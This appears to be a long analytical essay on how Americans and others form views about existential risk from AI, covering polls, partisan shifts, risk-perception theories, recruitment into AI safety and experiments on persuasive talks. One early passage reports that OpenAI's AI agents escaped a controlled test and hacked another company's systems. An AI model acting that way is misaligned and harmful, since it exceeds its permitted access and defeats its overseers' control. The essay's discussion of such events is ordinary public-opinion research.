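Headlines usually use the figure in the last column. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports an answer about the size of a risk as fear, and more than two fifths of that 63% chose only "moderate". The strong answers are more informative. Three pollsters used different wording in the autumn of 2026, and each found that between 33% and 38% of Americans picked the strongest option or options. About a third of the public therefore likely takes the possibility quite seriously, though these polls don't show what probability they would give it.

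### Did the events of 2026 change opinion?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over the danger of human extinction, and his colleague Evan Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The heads of several AI companies then called for slower development. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 69% of Americans said they had followed news of these calls. If laypeople form their views from the news, their views on AI risk should have changed.

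The public's general opinion of AI changed little. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. With about 1,300 respondents in each poll, a difference of up to four points could easily be due to chance. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Both questions are broad, so someone who already expected to lose her job to AI could have become much more worried about rogue agents without changing either answer.

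Concern about extinction seems to have risen since 2023, when YouGov found that fewer than one in five adults gave the strongest answer. Newer polls found about twice that share but used different wordings, and Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is easier to agree with than "will cause the end". YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides better evidence, comparing 2023 with September 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

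But the rise in liberals' fear of extinction probably began before the summer. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that 63% of liberal Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 45% in 2023. OpenAI had not yet disclosed anything about its agents. Pew's question is different from YouGov's, so the two series could have moved at different times. Still, it would be a mistake to attribute the whole nineteen-point rise to events in the last three months of a three-year period.

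The events may have had more influence in September itself. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reports a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain after the same week's warnings. It is unclear whether this will last, because pollsters interviewed people while the story was on the front pages, when even someone with no settled opinion would have had an answer ready.

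People also still seem to fear human misuse of AI more than autonomous AI, despite the news. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own. A mid-September YouGov survey found the same order, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* AI researchers also tend to name misuse as their biggest worry, so the public and the experts are closer on this point than headlines about extinction suggest.

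### Which laypeople worry

Demographic traits explain little about who is concerned about AI. A regression by Clearer Thinking, a group that runs online psychology studies, explained 8% of the variation in people's concern. Using it to guess each person's concern would give errors only about 4% smaller than guessing the average for everybody. Being a woman and being spiritual were the only traits that mattered, and both had modest effects. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern.

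The other 92% includes everything the model left out, such as what people have read and who their friends are, as well as random noise in their questionnaire answers. It therefore isn't evidence that people reasoned their way to their views.

#### Knowledge and use

People who say they know more about AI are more likely to fear that it will cause human extinction. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports on a late 2024 survey of 1,110 American adults, in which 36% were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI. If that group made up a tenth of the sample, the margin of error on the 49% would be about nine points. Respondents also rated their own knowledge, and someone who has watched many videos about rogue AI may well feel that she knows a great deal.

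The difference by how often people use AI is larger. In its poll on threats to humanity, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Using the tools may have shown people how capable AI is. People who never use AI may also rarely think about it, or the two groups may differ in age and politics.

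Women are generally warier of AI than men, but YouGov found that men were more likely to have used it for many purposes, including help with coding (19% of men and 7% of women). If use reliably made people worry, men should be more worried than women. The surveys measure different kinds of worry, so this isn't a contradiction, but it makes it less likely that use has a simple effect on worry.

A related YouGov poll asked how concerned people were about the possibility that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. People who had worked in the technology industry were about as likely to be concerned as adults overall (43% against 41%). They were more likely to say they were not concerned (51% against 45%), because fewer of them were undecided. People with industry experience seem more likely to have an opinion, without favouring either side.

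Tests of knowledge produce different results from self-ratings, at least for people's willingness to use AI. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found across several studies that people who understood AI less well were more open to using it. They were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to need human qualities. They also tended to be more afraid of AI's effect on humanity, so lower fear didn't explain their openness to using it.

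So enthusiasm for AI may not be the opposite of fear. A person can find a chatbot wonderful, use it every day and still suspect that something so magical might be dangerous. The finding also seems to conflict with the survey of self-rated knowledge, where the people who feared AI's effects were those who claimed to know most. People may judge their own knowledge badly. The two measures may also capture different things, since a test of how machine learning works measures something close to technical expertise, while people who say they know a lot about AI may be thinking partly of the arguments about its risks.

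#### Jobs, trust and politics

People who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about its other effects, according to CBS News. They may be reasoning that a system capable of replacing most workers would be powerful in other ways too. A simpler explanation is that people who dislike AI for one reason answer other questions about it pessimistically. The truck-driver result suggests that general dislike doesn't explain every answer, but it compared experts with the public, not laypeople with each other.

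A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. Distrust would be a sensible reason to worry, because the danger partly depends on whether companies test their systems properly and admit to failures. But these national figures don't show that the people who distrust the companies most also fear extinction most.

Politics is the predictor that has changed most. In 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Pew Research Center found the parties level in 2025, and by June 2026 the figures were 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats. The national figure had stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023 because the two parties were moving in opposite directions. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Views on jobs shifted in a similar way.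 The share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce employment rose from 58% to 75% in two years, while the share of Republicans stayed at about 70%.

Republicans' and Democrats' views of AI risk diverged even though AI itself did not become safer for one group and more dangerous for the other. Donald Trump has backed fast development and called warnings about AI a "hoax", so the obvious explanation is that people take cues from politicians and from others in their party. This favours the hypothesis that people adopt the views of those around them. But Democrats might also reason that AI is riskier under a government they don't trust to regulate it, which would be a response to evidence. Some of the change could even come from people switching parties.

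The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. But in Politico's poll, 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and the left was ahead only on less extreme answers. CBS News concluded in the same month that views of AI don't closely follow partisanship. Clearer Thinking's finding that politics had no significant effect is compatible with Pew's trend if the finding comes from the period when the parties' views were crossing over.

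Perez and Dutta (2025) found that in Britain, too, people's left–right political position was associated with how they saw the benefits and disadvantages of various uses of AI.

Pollsters routinely record party, age and sex. They much less often ask how many of a person's friends worry about AI, how often the subject comes up at dinner, or what science fiction the person has watched. These questions would measure incidental social experience more directly than party membership does, but the answers would still be hard to interpret because people choose their friends and films.

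### Three theories of risk perception

Long before AI became a public issue, psychologists and social scientists were studying why laypeople and experts disagree about danger. Three of their theories make different predictions about who will worry and when.

#### Dread and unfamiliarity

Paul Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, argued that laypeople judge a hazard by qualities that a count of deaths leaves out. He called one group of qualities dread, which is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, fatal and capable of killing many people at once. Another group concerns how unknown the hazard is, meaning how new it is, how hard it is to observe and how slowly its effects appear. Experts' ratings follow expected deaths more closely. In studies Slovic describes, college students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies,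 while experts ranked it twentieth.

An AI that escapes human control scores high on both groups of qualities, so Slovic's theory predicts that laypeople will see a large risk and want strict regulation. Polling supports the prediction about regulation. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of respondents said they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But the experts Pew surveyed were about as likely as the public to worry that regulation would be too weak, and the theory doesn't explain this similarity well.

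The theory also predicts that people should fear AI less as they get used to it. But frequent users were far more likely than non-users to be concerned about AI ending humanity. A defender of the theory could reply that people who chat with a familiar assistant learn nothing about a future system that nobody can switch off. Dread explains people's fears better than unfamiliarity does. More Americans thought nuclear weapons were likely to wipe out humanity than thought AI was, although nuclear weapons have been around for eighty years. Slovic himself found that dread mattered more than unfamiliarity for laypeople.

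#### Social amplification

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Roger Kasperson and colleagues (1988) sought to explain why some minor accidents cause enormous public reactions while some serious hazards cause almost none. They argued that information about an event passes through journalists, officials, campaigners and acquaintances, each of whom can make it seem more or less alarming. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody directly, but it changed the prospects of the whole nuclear industry because people took it as a sign of what else could go wrong.

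The hack by OpenAI's agents fits this description, since people were alarmed less by the damage than by what it seemed to show about future systems. If the theory is right, concern should rise with coverage, rise most among people who follow the story or hear about it from friends, and fade when attention moves on. General concern did not rise much in the polls taken soon after the events. The trend in concern about extinction fits the theory better, because it has risen since 2023 among liberals but not among conservatives, and the two groups hear about AI from different politicians and media.

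That flexibility is also a weakness, because the theory can explain a rise in concern by saying that journalists amplified the risk, and the lack of a rise by saying that somebody played it down. A proper test would measure what people had heard and from whom before measuring how much their views changed. Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, tested one part of the theory on Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018. They found that talk of existential risk from AI became popular in late 2014, after well-known experts spoke out, although no disaster had occurred. The posts show what people were discussing, but not whether they believed it.

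#### Knowledge that divides

*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (Dan Kahan and colleagues, 2012) reports a study of 1,540 American adults. Those who scored higher on tests of science and numeracy were further apart in their views on climate change, when they should have been closer together if people disagreed because they didn't understand the science. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among people with egalitarian and communitarian values, and with less concern among people with hierarchical and individualist values. Kahan argued that people use their knowledge to defend their group's position, because an individual's belief about the climate has no effect on the climate but can lead her to lose friends.

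Applied to AI, the theory predicts no political divide as long as people's views on AI don't signal which side they are on. Once they do, the parties should separate, and their best-informed members should separate most. Pew's figures by party fit the first prediction. Between 2023 and 2026, views shifted among strong liberals and strong conservatives, while moderates in both parties hardly changed. People with strong political views tend to follow politics more closely, so this pattern hints at the second prediction, but following politics isn't the same as knowing about AI.

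The decisive comparison would be between well-informed and poorly informed people within each party, with knowledge measured by a test rather than a self-rating. If knowledge made Democrats more worried and Republicans less worried, the two effects could cancel out in an average of everyone surveyed, and knowledge would appear to make no difference.

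## How concerned people came to their views

Pollsters seldom ask members of the public which friends or books shaped their views on AI. Organisations that want more people to work on AI safety do ask their recruits about such influences, and most recruits name several, such as a website, a friend and a student group. But these questions are mainly about how people joined a movement or found a job, and few are about what convinced them that AI is dangerous.

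### Friends, websites and books

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them consider AI risk one of the world's biggest problems, alongside global poverty and animal suffering. In *EA Survey 2022*, 22.6% of respondents had first heard of EA from someone they knew, 13.5% from 80,000 Hours and 13.1% from a book, article or blog post. When respondents could choose everything that was important in getting them involved, 58% chose 80,000 Hours and 44% chose personal contact. The 2024 figures were similar, except that the share who first heard of EA from someone they knew had fallen to 17.9%.

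Chance plays a large part in these first encounters. In 2024, researchers went through 1,196 descriptions of how people had heard of effective altruism. In 31% of cases, someone had set out to reach the person, for instance with an advertisement or a student group. In another 24%, the person had come across something effective altruists had written. In the other 45%, they had heard in some other way, such as from a friend or a news story.

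*A taxonomy of EA origin stories* distinguishes people whose friends convinced them from people who only learned of EA from a friend and already agreed with its ideas or needed little persuading. In the survey it draws on, 126 respondents had first heard of EA from friends, but 237 said personal contact was important in getting them involved. At least 111 people therefore credited personal contact even though they had not first heard of EA from a friend.

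Personal contact also seems to matter more for staying involved in EA than for joining it. In 2024, 61% of highly engaged members called it important for their involvement, compared with 27% of less engaged members. The two groups differed much less in how many had first heard of EA from someone they knew (20% and 16%). We would expect this if people adopt the views of those they spend time with. But people who go to many events because they find the ideas convincing will also make friends there, so the friendships could be a result of their conviction.

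The books that bring people into EA are mostly not about AI. Of the 111 people who named one in 2024, 30% chose William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* and 21% chose Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, both about helping others effectively. Only about 5% named *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an online novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk. A member may therefore have joined because of an argument about malaria nets and heard the argument about AI later, from people whose judgement she had come to trust. Even if that trust was reasonable, coming across a book about charity by chance would have affected whether she took AI risk seriously.

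These shares depend partly on who advertises the survey. When the researchers left out people who reached the 2024 survey through 80,000 Hours, the share who first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%. People who had lost interest in EA were also unlikely to see the survey.

### People who work on long-term risks

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports on a survey whose sample is closer to the people who work on AI safety. In late 2020, Open Philanthropy invited about 200 people, most of whom were involved or interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the distant future and includes AI safety. The survey asked what had most increased the good they expected to do. Across a list of 34 organisations, writings and groups, respondents gave 60–70% of the credit to organisations, 20–30% to books and other writing, and 10–20% to meetup groups and discussion platforms.

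A different question also let people credit conversations with particular individuals. Those individuals received about 30% of the credit, organisations 40%, writing 15% and groups 10%. Writing looks much less important when people can also credit a friend's advice, but the works of Yudkowsky, Singer and the philosopher Nick Bostrom still scored about as well as whole organisations.

On average, respondents had first heard of these ideas at the age of 20. Student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40–55% of the credit that went to EA groups. Hardly anyone chooses a university because it has an AI risk reading group, so this looks like incidental social experience. The concentration in these four universities could also reflect how Open Philanthropy found respondents, because it mostly invited people its staff and advisers knew and expected to do a lot of good. It would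 have had more difficulty finding someone who became just as worried at a university without such a group.

Rose describes the survey as mainly a collection of success stories. It captured very little about people who began moving towards this work and then turned away. The question about doing good is also a poor measure of belief. A researcher who has feared AI since she was a teenager may give 80,000 Hours most of the credit because it helped her find a job.

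### What a book can do

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made a book-length case for AI risk, including the argument from instrumental convergence. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, which draws on interviews with people in the field, calls it one of the main books on AI risk when the interviewees were becoming interested. It also suggests that newcomers may now do better with more recent books, such as Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*.

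In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a wider audience. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose what a system will end up wanting. They conclude that a superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should stop anyone from building one. The EA and Open Philanthropy surveys came before the book, so they can't show whether it has brought people into the field.

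The study hypothesis is most likely to hold for people who came to their views through a book. A reader has hours to follow the argument and can stop to look for mistakes, and nobody is watching her reaction. But usually either she or a friend chose the book.

We also don't know how many people read the same book and remained unconvinced. Even if we knew that every safety researcher had read *Superintelligence*, we couldn't tell whether it had persuaded half of its readers or one in a thousand.

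Even simple reports of what convinced people can be unreliable. One writer asked people on an AI safety course who already had a background in machine learning what had first persuaded them. Three gave usable answers, and the writer reported that all three credited *Superintelligence*. A reader then replied that they had been one of the people asked and had not mentioned the book. Either the writer left out an answer or someone's memory was wrong. In a sample of three, one different answer changes the result considerably.

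### Four days in Bodega Bay

The AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops combined arguments about AI risk with social contact. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, ran them with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques. According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, participants spent four days together in a former bed-and-breakfast on the Californian coast. The organisers looked for technically skilled people in communities whose style of thinking they admired, such as functional programmers. They paid all the costs, including flights from anywhere in the world. The last workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020.

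CFAR's progress report (2019) openly describes the purpose as recruiting and training people for technical alignment research. About half of the teaching was on reasoning and half on alignment. One technique was "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for a claim that would change each person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Participants also had sessions of "circling", in which a group talks about what its members are feeling at that moment.

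In *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, Arthur describes the workshop as a participant who was never convinced. He had worked on logic and automata theory, had read Yudkowsky's novel and some of his essays, and applied to MIRI after seeing a job advertisement Yudkowsky shared in February 2019. MIRI wanted to meet him at a workshop before deciding whether to hire him.

One speaker argued that computers would soon have enough power to simulate a human brain, and even the whole evolution of life, then asked the participants what was wrong with this reasoning. Arthur replied that one would also have to simulate the environment in which the brains lived. He thought the approach made no sense, since complicated programs don't start working just because the hardware is fast enough. He kept this to himself, partly because it was hard to put into words and partly because he thought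 it wouldn't help him get the job.

His silence is a small example of normative influence. The speaker had sincerely asked for objections, but a job candidate had a reason to hold one back. The pressure changed what he said on that occasion but not what he believed, and he voiced his doubts openly at other times.

The workshop did help Arthur understand why he disagreed with the staff, though he still disagreed afterwards. After the double crux lesson, he asked staff why they thought the risk was so high. One of them said that fewer than ten breakthroughs separated us from AGI. Arthur came to think that they disagreed mainly because he was far more pessimistic about the future of research. He thought that companies would not pay for decades of basic science and that universities had less and less money for it.

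A MIRI staff member told Arthur that his questions showed he didn't really understand the risks. This is a convenient way to explain any disagreement, and it resembles Field's claim that sceptics tend not to know the alignment research. The recruiter replied beneath Arthur's post and gave a more ordinary reason for turning him down. He had suspected beforehand that Arthur had too little background in AI safety to start immediately, and the workshop confirmed it.

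The replies also corrected Arthur's memory. He had written that Anna Salamon, who taught at the workshop, gave participants a rule not to discuss AI safety with people who hadn't asked to hear about it. She said she had only described her own usual practice. He also remembered a neuroscientist being glad that his attempt to simulate a worm's brain had failed. The neuroscientist said he had never held that view. Arthur was alarmed at how much he had misremembered about a few days. Respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey were mostly recalling influences from two to five years earlier, with nobody to correct them.

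### What the organisers measured

CFAR reported in December 2019 that 12 AIRCS graduates had gone on to jobs or internships in technical safety research. It believed the workshop had played a non-trivial part in nine of these cases. It also looked at 66 alignment researchers in five organisations and found that 38 had attended some kind of workshop. CFAR thought workshops had helped to cause at least 15 of the 66 careers. Some of the other attendees may have gone because they already worked in the field or planned to.

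CFAR acknowledged that neither its staff nor the participants could predict well what people would have done without a workshop. It also reported that many participants said the workshop made them comfortable seriously considering alignment work, though CFAR did not know why. A good answer to an objection might have this effect, and so might spending four days with clever programmers who didn't find the subject ridiculous.

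Later programmes have reached many more people. An online alignment course in 2022 had 342 participants. Its organisers estimated that 18 were working on AI safety when the course accepted them, and that 123 were doing so roughly full-time by early 2024. They thought that 20 of the 105 newcomers would not have been in the field without the course, and that the other 85 probably would have been, though perhaps later or less well prepared.

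| What organisers counted | Number | Careers they thought their programme helped to cause |
|---|---|---|
| AIRCS graduates who took a technical safety job or internship | 12 | 9 |
| Alignment researchers in five organisations who had attended a workshop | 38 of 66 | At least 15 |
| Participants in the 2022 online course who newly worked on AI safety | 105 of 342 | 20 |

Some of the numbers in the last column cover careers that a programme played some part in, while others cover only careers that people have because of the programme. All of them rely on the judgement of organisers who wanted their programmes to succeed. The online course's organisers credited themselves with less than a fifth of the newcomers. If they were right, selection explains a large part of why the course's graduates were so much more involved in AI safety than its entrants.

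None of these figures directly measures belief. Someone can finish a course convinced that AI is dangerous and return to her job as an accountant. Someone else can take a safety job because the technical problems are interesting.

### Reading groups and fellowships

A student can now move through a series of programmes, each requiring more interest than the one before. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is the curriculum of an eight-week reading group run by the student organisation MIT AI Alignment. Students meet weekly in small groups, with an experienced facilitator and no homework. They study trends in AI, evidence that systems can pursue unintended goals, proposed safety methods and AI policy. A participant in another introductory programme praised much of what it taught but wished it had included more counterarguments to the classic case for AI risk.

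Students who enjoy a reading group may go on to a workshop. *Are we cooked?* (edwardf8, 2026) describes one that the MIT group held with its counterpart at Harvard. According to edwardf8, such workshops help people who are already interested to focus by surrounding them with like-minded people. This could help an able student learn faster, but it also makes it harder to tell how much students are influenced by what they study and how much by the people around them.

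The next step is a fellowship such as MATS, which pairs beginning safety researchers with mentors. About 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026 and about 120 received offers, so the fellows were highly selected.

In a 2025 survey of former MATS fellows, 32 respondents said the fellowship had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 said it had given them professional connections and 21 said a mentor had given them a reference. The survey summary describes connections and credentials as more important than skills, although skills were the most common single answer. That description makes more sense if the CV, connections and reference answers are combined, but the same person may have given all three. MATS also warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond. The results provide a fair amount of information about how the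 fellowship helps people's careers, but they don't show whether it changes their estimate of the risk.

Established researchers have a social route into the subject too. *Past Events*, a page by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, lists an Alignment Workshop in San Francisco in February 2023 that 80 leading machine learning researchers attended. A second took place in New Orleans that December, just before the NeurIPS conference. At such an event, a professor learns which of her peers take alignment seriously, which she wouldn't learn from reading about it alone. If she wonders whether the subject is respectable, that may matter as much as the talks.

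### A community seen from outside

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues studied the wider network of forums, funders and researchers. They examined online forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into an "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and that the community's recruitment and research reinforce each other.

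Ahmed and her colleagues illustrate this with an imagined computer science student who wants to use her skills ethically. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums and takes a job building language models. In her spare time, she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. All of this can shape her views without anyone deceiving her. The people who gave her one source also tend to lead her to the next, so she may seldom meet a good critic.

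Students in every field learn partly from the people around them, so the important questions are whether they hear serious objections and whether people who accept those objections can stay in the group. Ethnographers can describe how ideas move through a community, but they can't tell how many members would believe something else if they had met different people.

Membership in the community may be a weak guide to what someone believes, since people can join for the company or the funding without accepting all its ideas. In an interview for Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed recalls people in EA clothing who told her they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. She also describes computer science professors who accepted grants from the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, without looking into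 the ideas behind the money.

Some people who want to improve AI safety research accept part of the criticism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites Ahmed and her colleagues on the community's reliance on trust and reputation, and on the risk that everyone will think alike. It proposes that researchers document their claims, share their materials and disclose attempts to find faults in their work, so that outsiders can check the results. This would make mistakes easier to catch, but would do less to change who joins the field.

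Interviewers within the field have also tried to reduce deference. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), they asked experts to answer from their own understanding of the world rather than rely on others' opinions. The request is sensible, but people may no longer be able to tell which of their beliefs they worked out themselves. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who worry about existential risk escaped some of academia's problems by building their own institutions, but may also have lost some of its strengths.

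The critics' views also developed among colleagues who shared many of their values, though this doesn't make their findings wrong. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the special issue in which Ahmed's paper appeared, told Hendrix that she had gathered papers on power and AI that were struggling to find a publisher. The contributors then helped review one another's work. Burrell placed herself among the social scientists sometimes called the "AI ethics" community.

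### What individuals say changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. His reasons were technical. GPT-4 could do more than he had expected, and many copies of a digital model can share what each of them learns, which human brains can't do. These reasons explain why he expects smarter machines sooner, but he needed further arguments to conclude that they might take control.

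Bengio has given a more mixed account. He says that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made him expect human-level AI much earlier than before, and that thinking about his young grandson's future made the danger hard to ignore. In an August 2023 essay, he discussed how difficult it is for researchers to accept that their life's work could be harmful. Evidence seems to have changed his forecast, while concern for his grandson helped him face it. His career gave him a reason to resist the conclusion, so he was not simply believing what was comfortable.

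LeCun knew the same technology and came to the opposite conclusion, also for a technical reason. In October 2023, he told the Financial Times that it was premature to debate existential risk before anyone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. At the time he worked for Meta, which had an interest in people not fearing AI, while Hinton had just left his job at Google. But we can't tell from this whose argument is better. Their disagreement suggests that people can share technical expertise, and even decades of professional history, and still reach very different judgements.

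Some less famous people describe learning from other people's mistakes. A commenter named Raemon, replying to *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* in September 2025, says he was wary of the case for AI risk at first because a clever argument might persuade him even if it were false. Over four years he read replies by critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, and became more convinced because he thought they missed the main points. He adds that some critics have since engaged with most of those points. His reading was a kind of study, but he mainly learned that certain critics were weak, and a better critic he hadn't read could still have been right.

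In a forum discussion titled *The AI people have been right a lot*, another commenter says they used to think AI was unimportant and that a forecast of AGI by 2047 was "ludicrously optimistic". Rapid progress then convinced them that the safety community had been right about where AI was heading. It would be reasonable to trust a group more after a good prediction, but being right about the speed of progress is weaker support for the group's views on catastrophe.

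People also move away from the community. Émile Torres told Hendrix in 2024 that they had spent ten years in the movement, doing much of their work on AI safety, and now focused on AI ethics and social justice. Torres describes this as a wholly different perspective on the technology. Their case shows that people can know the arguments and still leave, although Torres also found new colleagues who shared the new outlook, including the AI researcher Timnit Gebru.

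Research can easily miss such people. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) drew on interviews with six people who worked on the risk, but no sceptics. The researchers explained that they lacked the resources for a representative sample and expected to learn most from people who knew the evidence. That was practical for a review of the arguments, but a study of why people believe those arguments would also need to interview sceptics such as Arthur and former members such as Torres, who know much of the same material.

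## What a talk, a video or an article does to opinion

Researchers can ask for people's opinions just before and just after they hear an argument, which avoids relying on memory. They can also pick at random who hears it, so that the result doesn't depend on who chose to listen. Studies of both kinds find that a single talk, video or article tends to raise people's estimates of the risk from AI, usually by less than ten percentage points. Nearly all of them stopped measuring within minutes, so we know little about whether the change lasts.

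### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people went to a public lecture at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, the book's co-author, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human data. The audience then had 13 minutes for questions.

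Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after the event. They used AI Impacts' question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but told people to assume that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded, and had them choose from seven ranges instead of writing in an answer. Of the 89 people they could match across both surveys, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. If those who changed their answer had been equally likely to raise or lower it, such a lopsided result would almost never occur.

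The median answer went from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares also describe this as a rise from 50% to 70%, which makes the change sound bigger than it was. If each range is treated as its midpoint, the mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

People who had heard little about the argument before moved much more than those who knew it well.

| Heard or read about the argument before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
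|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect roughly this pattern if people were learning from the argument, since a newcomer hears it for the first time and someone who has read the book hears little that is new. We would also expect it if newcomers simply held their opinions more loosely and any good speaker could sway them.

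Familiarity with the subject did not predict people's estimates when they arrived, but by the end of the evening those who knew it best gave lower figures. A pollster who had surveyed the audience only as it left would have found that people who know more worry less, and might have based a theory on a pattern that had formed only about an hour earlier.

The result is much weaker for experts than for newcomers. Only two of the ten experts changed their opinion, and Kestin and Soares call the evidence of a downward trend weak. They suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with Kestin's counterarguments. But the experts had rated their own knowledge of the risk arguments, which measures familiarity with AI safety, not technical expertise. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, so someone surprised by the talk may have decided that she had known very little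 before.

People's average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase among those who had heard little before. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. But a persuasive talk would probably make people more confident whether or not its argument was sound.

Soares was the speaker, an author of the book and an author of the study. The audience knew which way he hoped their opinions would move, and although the poll was anonymous, some may have answered to please him. No comparison group heard a different talk, and nobody surveyed the audience again a month later. Another 40 people filled in the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left because they were unimpressed. If all 40 had answered again without changing their minds, the share who moved up would have been 22% instead of 33%.

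Most of what set the audience apart after the talk was already present before it. Kestin and Soares recorded a mean estimate of 50.5% before the talk, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' version of the question in 2023. That 34-point gap is more than five times the effect of the talk. The assumption of unimpeded companies, the ranges and more than two years of progress in AI explain some of it. But 93% of the audience also agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who answered the same question in 2024. Some of the audience had probably come because of something they had read, so even this selection effect may partly reflect learning.

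### When chance decides who reads what

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three randomised experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group saw five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group saw headlines about present harms such as bias, and a third saw headlines about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in how sensational they were.

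The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. This is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run.

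The rating is hard to interpret because participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. A reader who came to think that AI could end humanity, but didn't expect it to, might still give a high rating. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first study and later asked about capability, likelihood and impact separately.

The study mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, and found no consistent evidence that it does. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones. The headlines slightly increased one worry but did not change how people ranked the dangers overall. This is about the effect one would expect from a minute or two of reading, and it is much smaller than the change of outlook that Hinton or Bengio describes.

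Whole articles and videos seem to change opinion more. In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, showed each of 350 Americans one of seven news items. Average estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose after every item. The largest increase, 11 points, followed a *Time* article by Yudkowsky calling for AI development to be shut down. Estimates rose by about 9 points after interviews on CNN and CNBC, and the smallest increases were about 4 points. Concern rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

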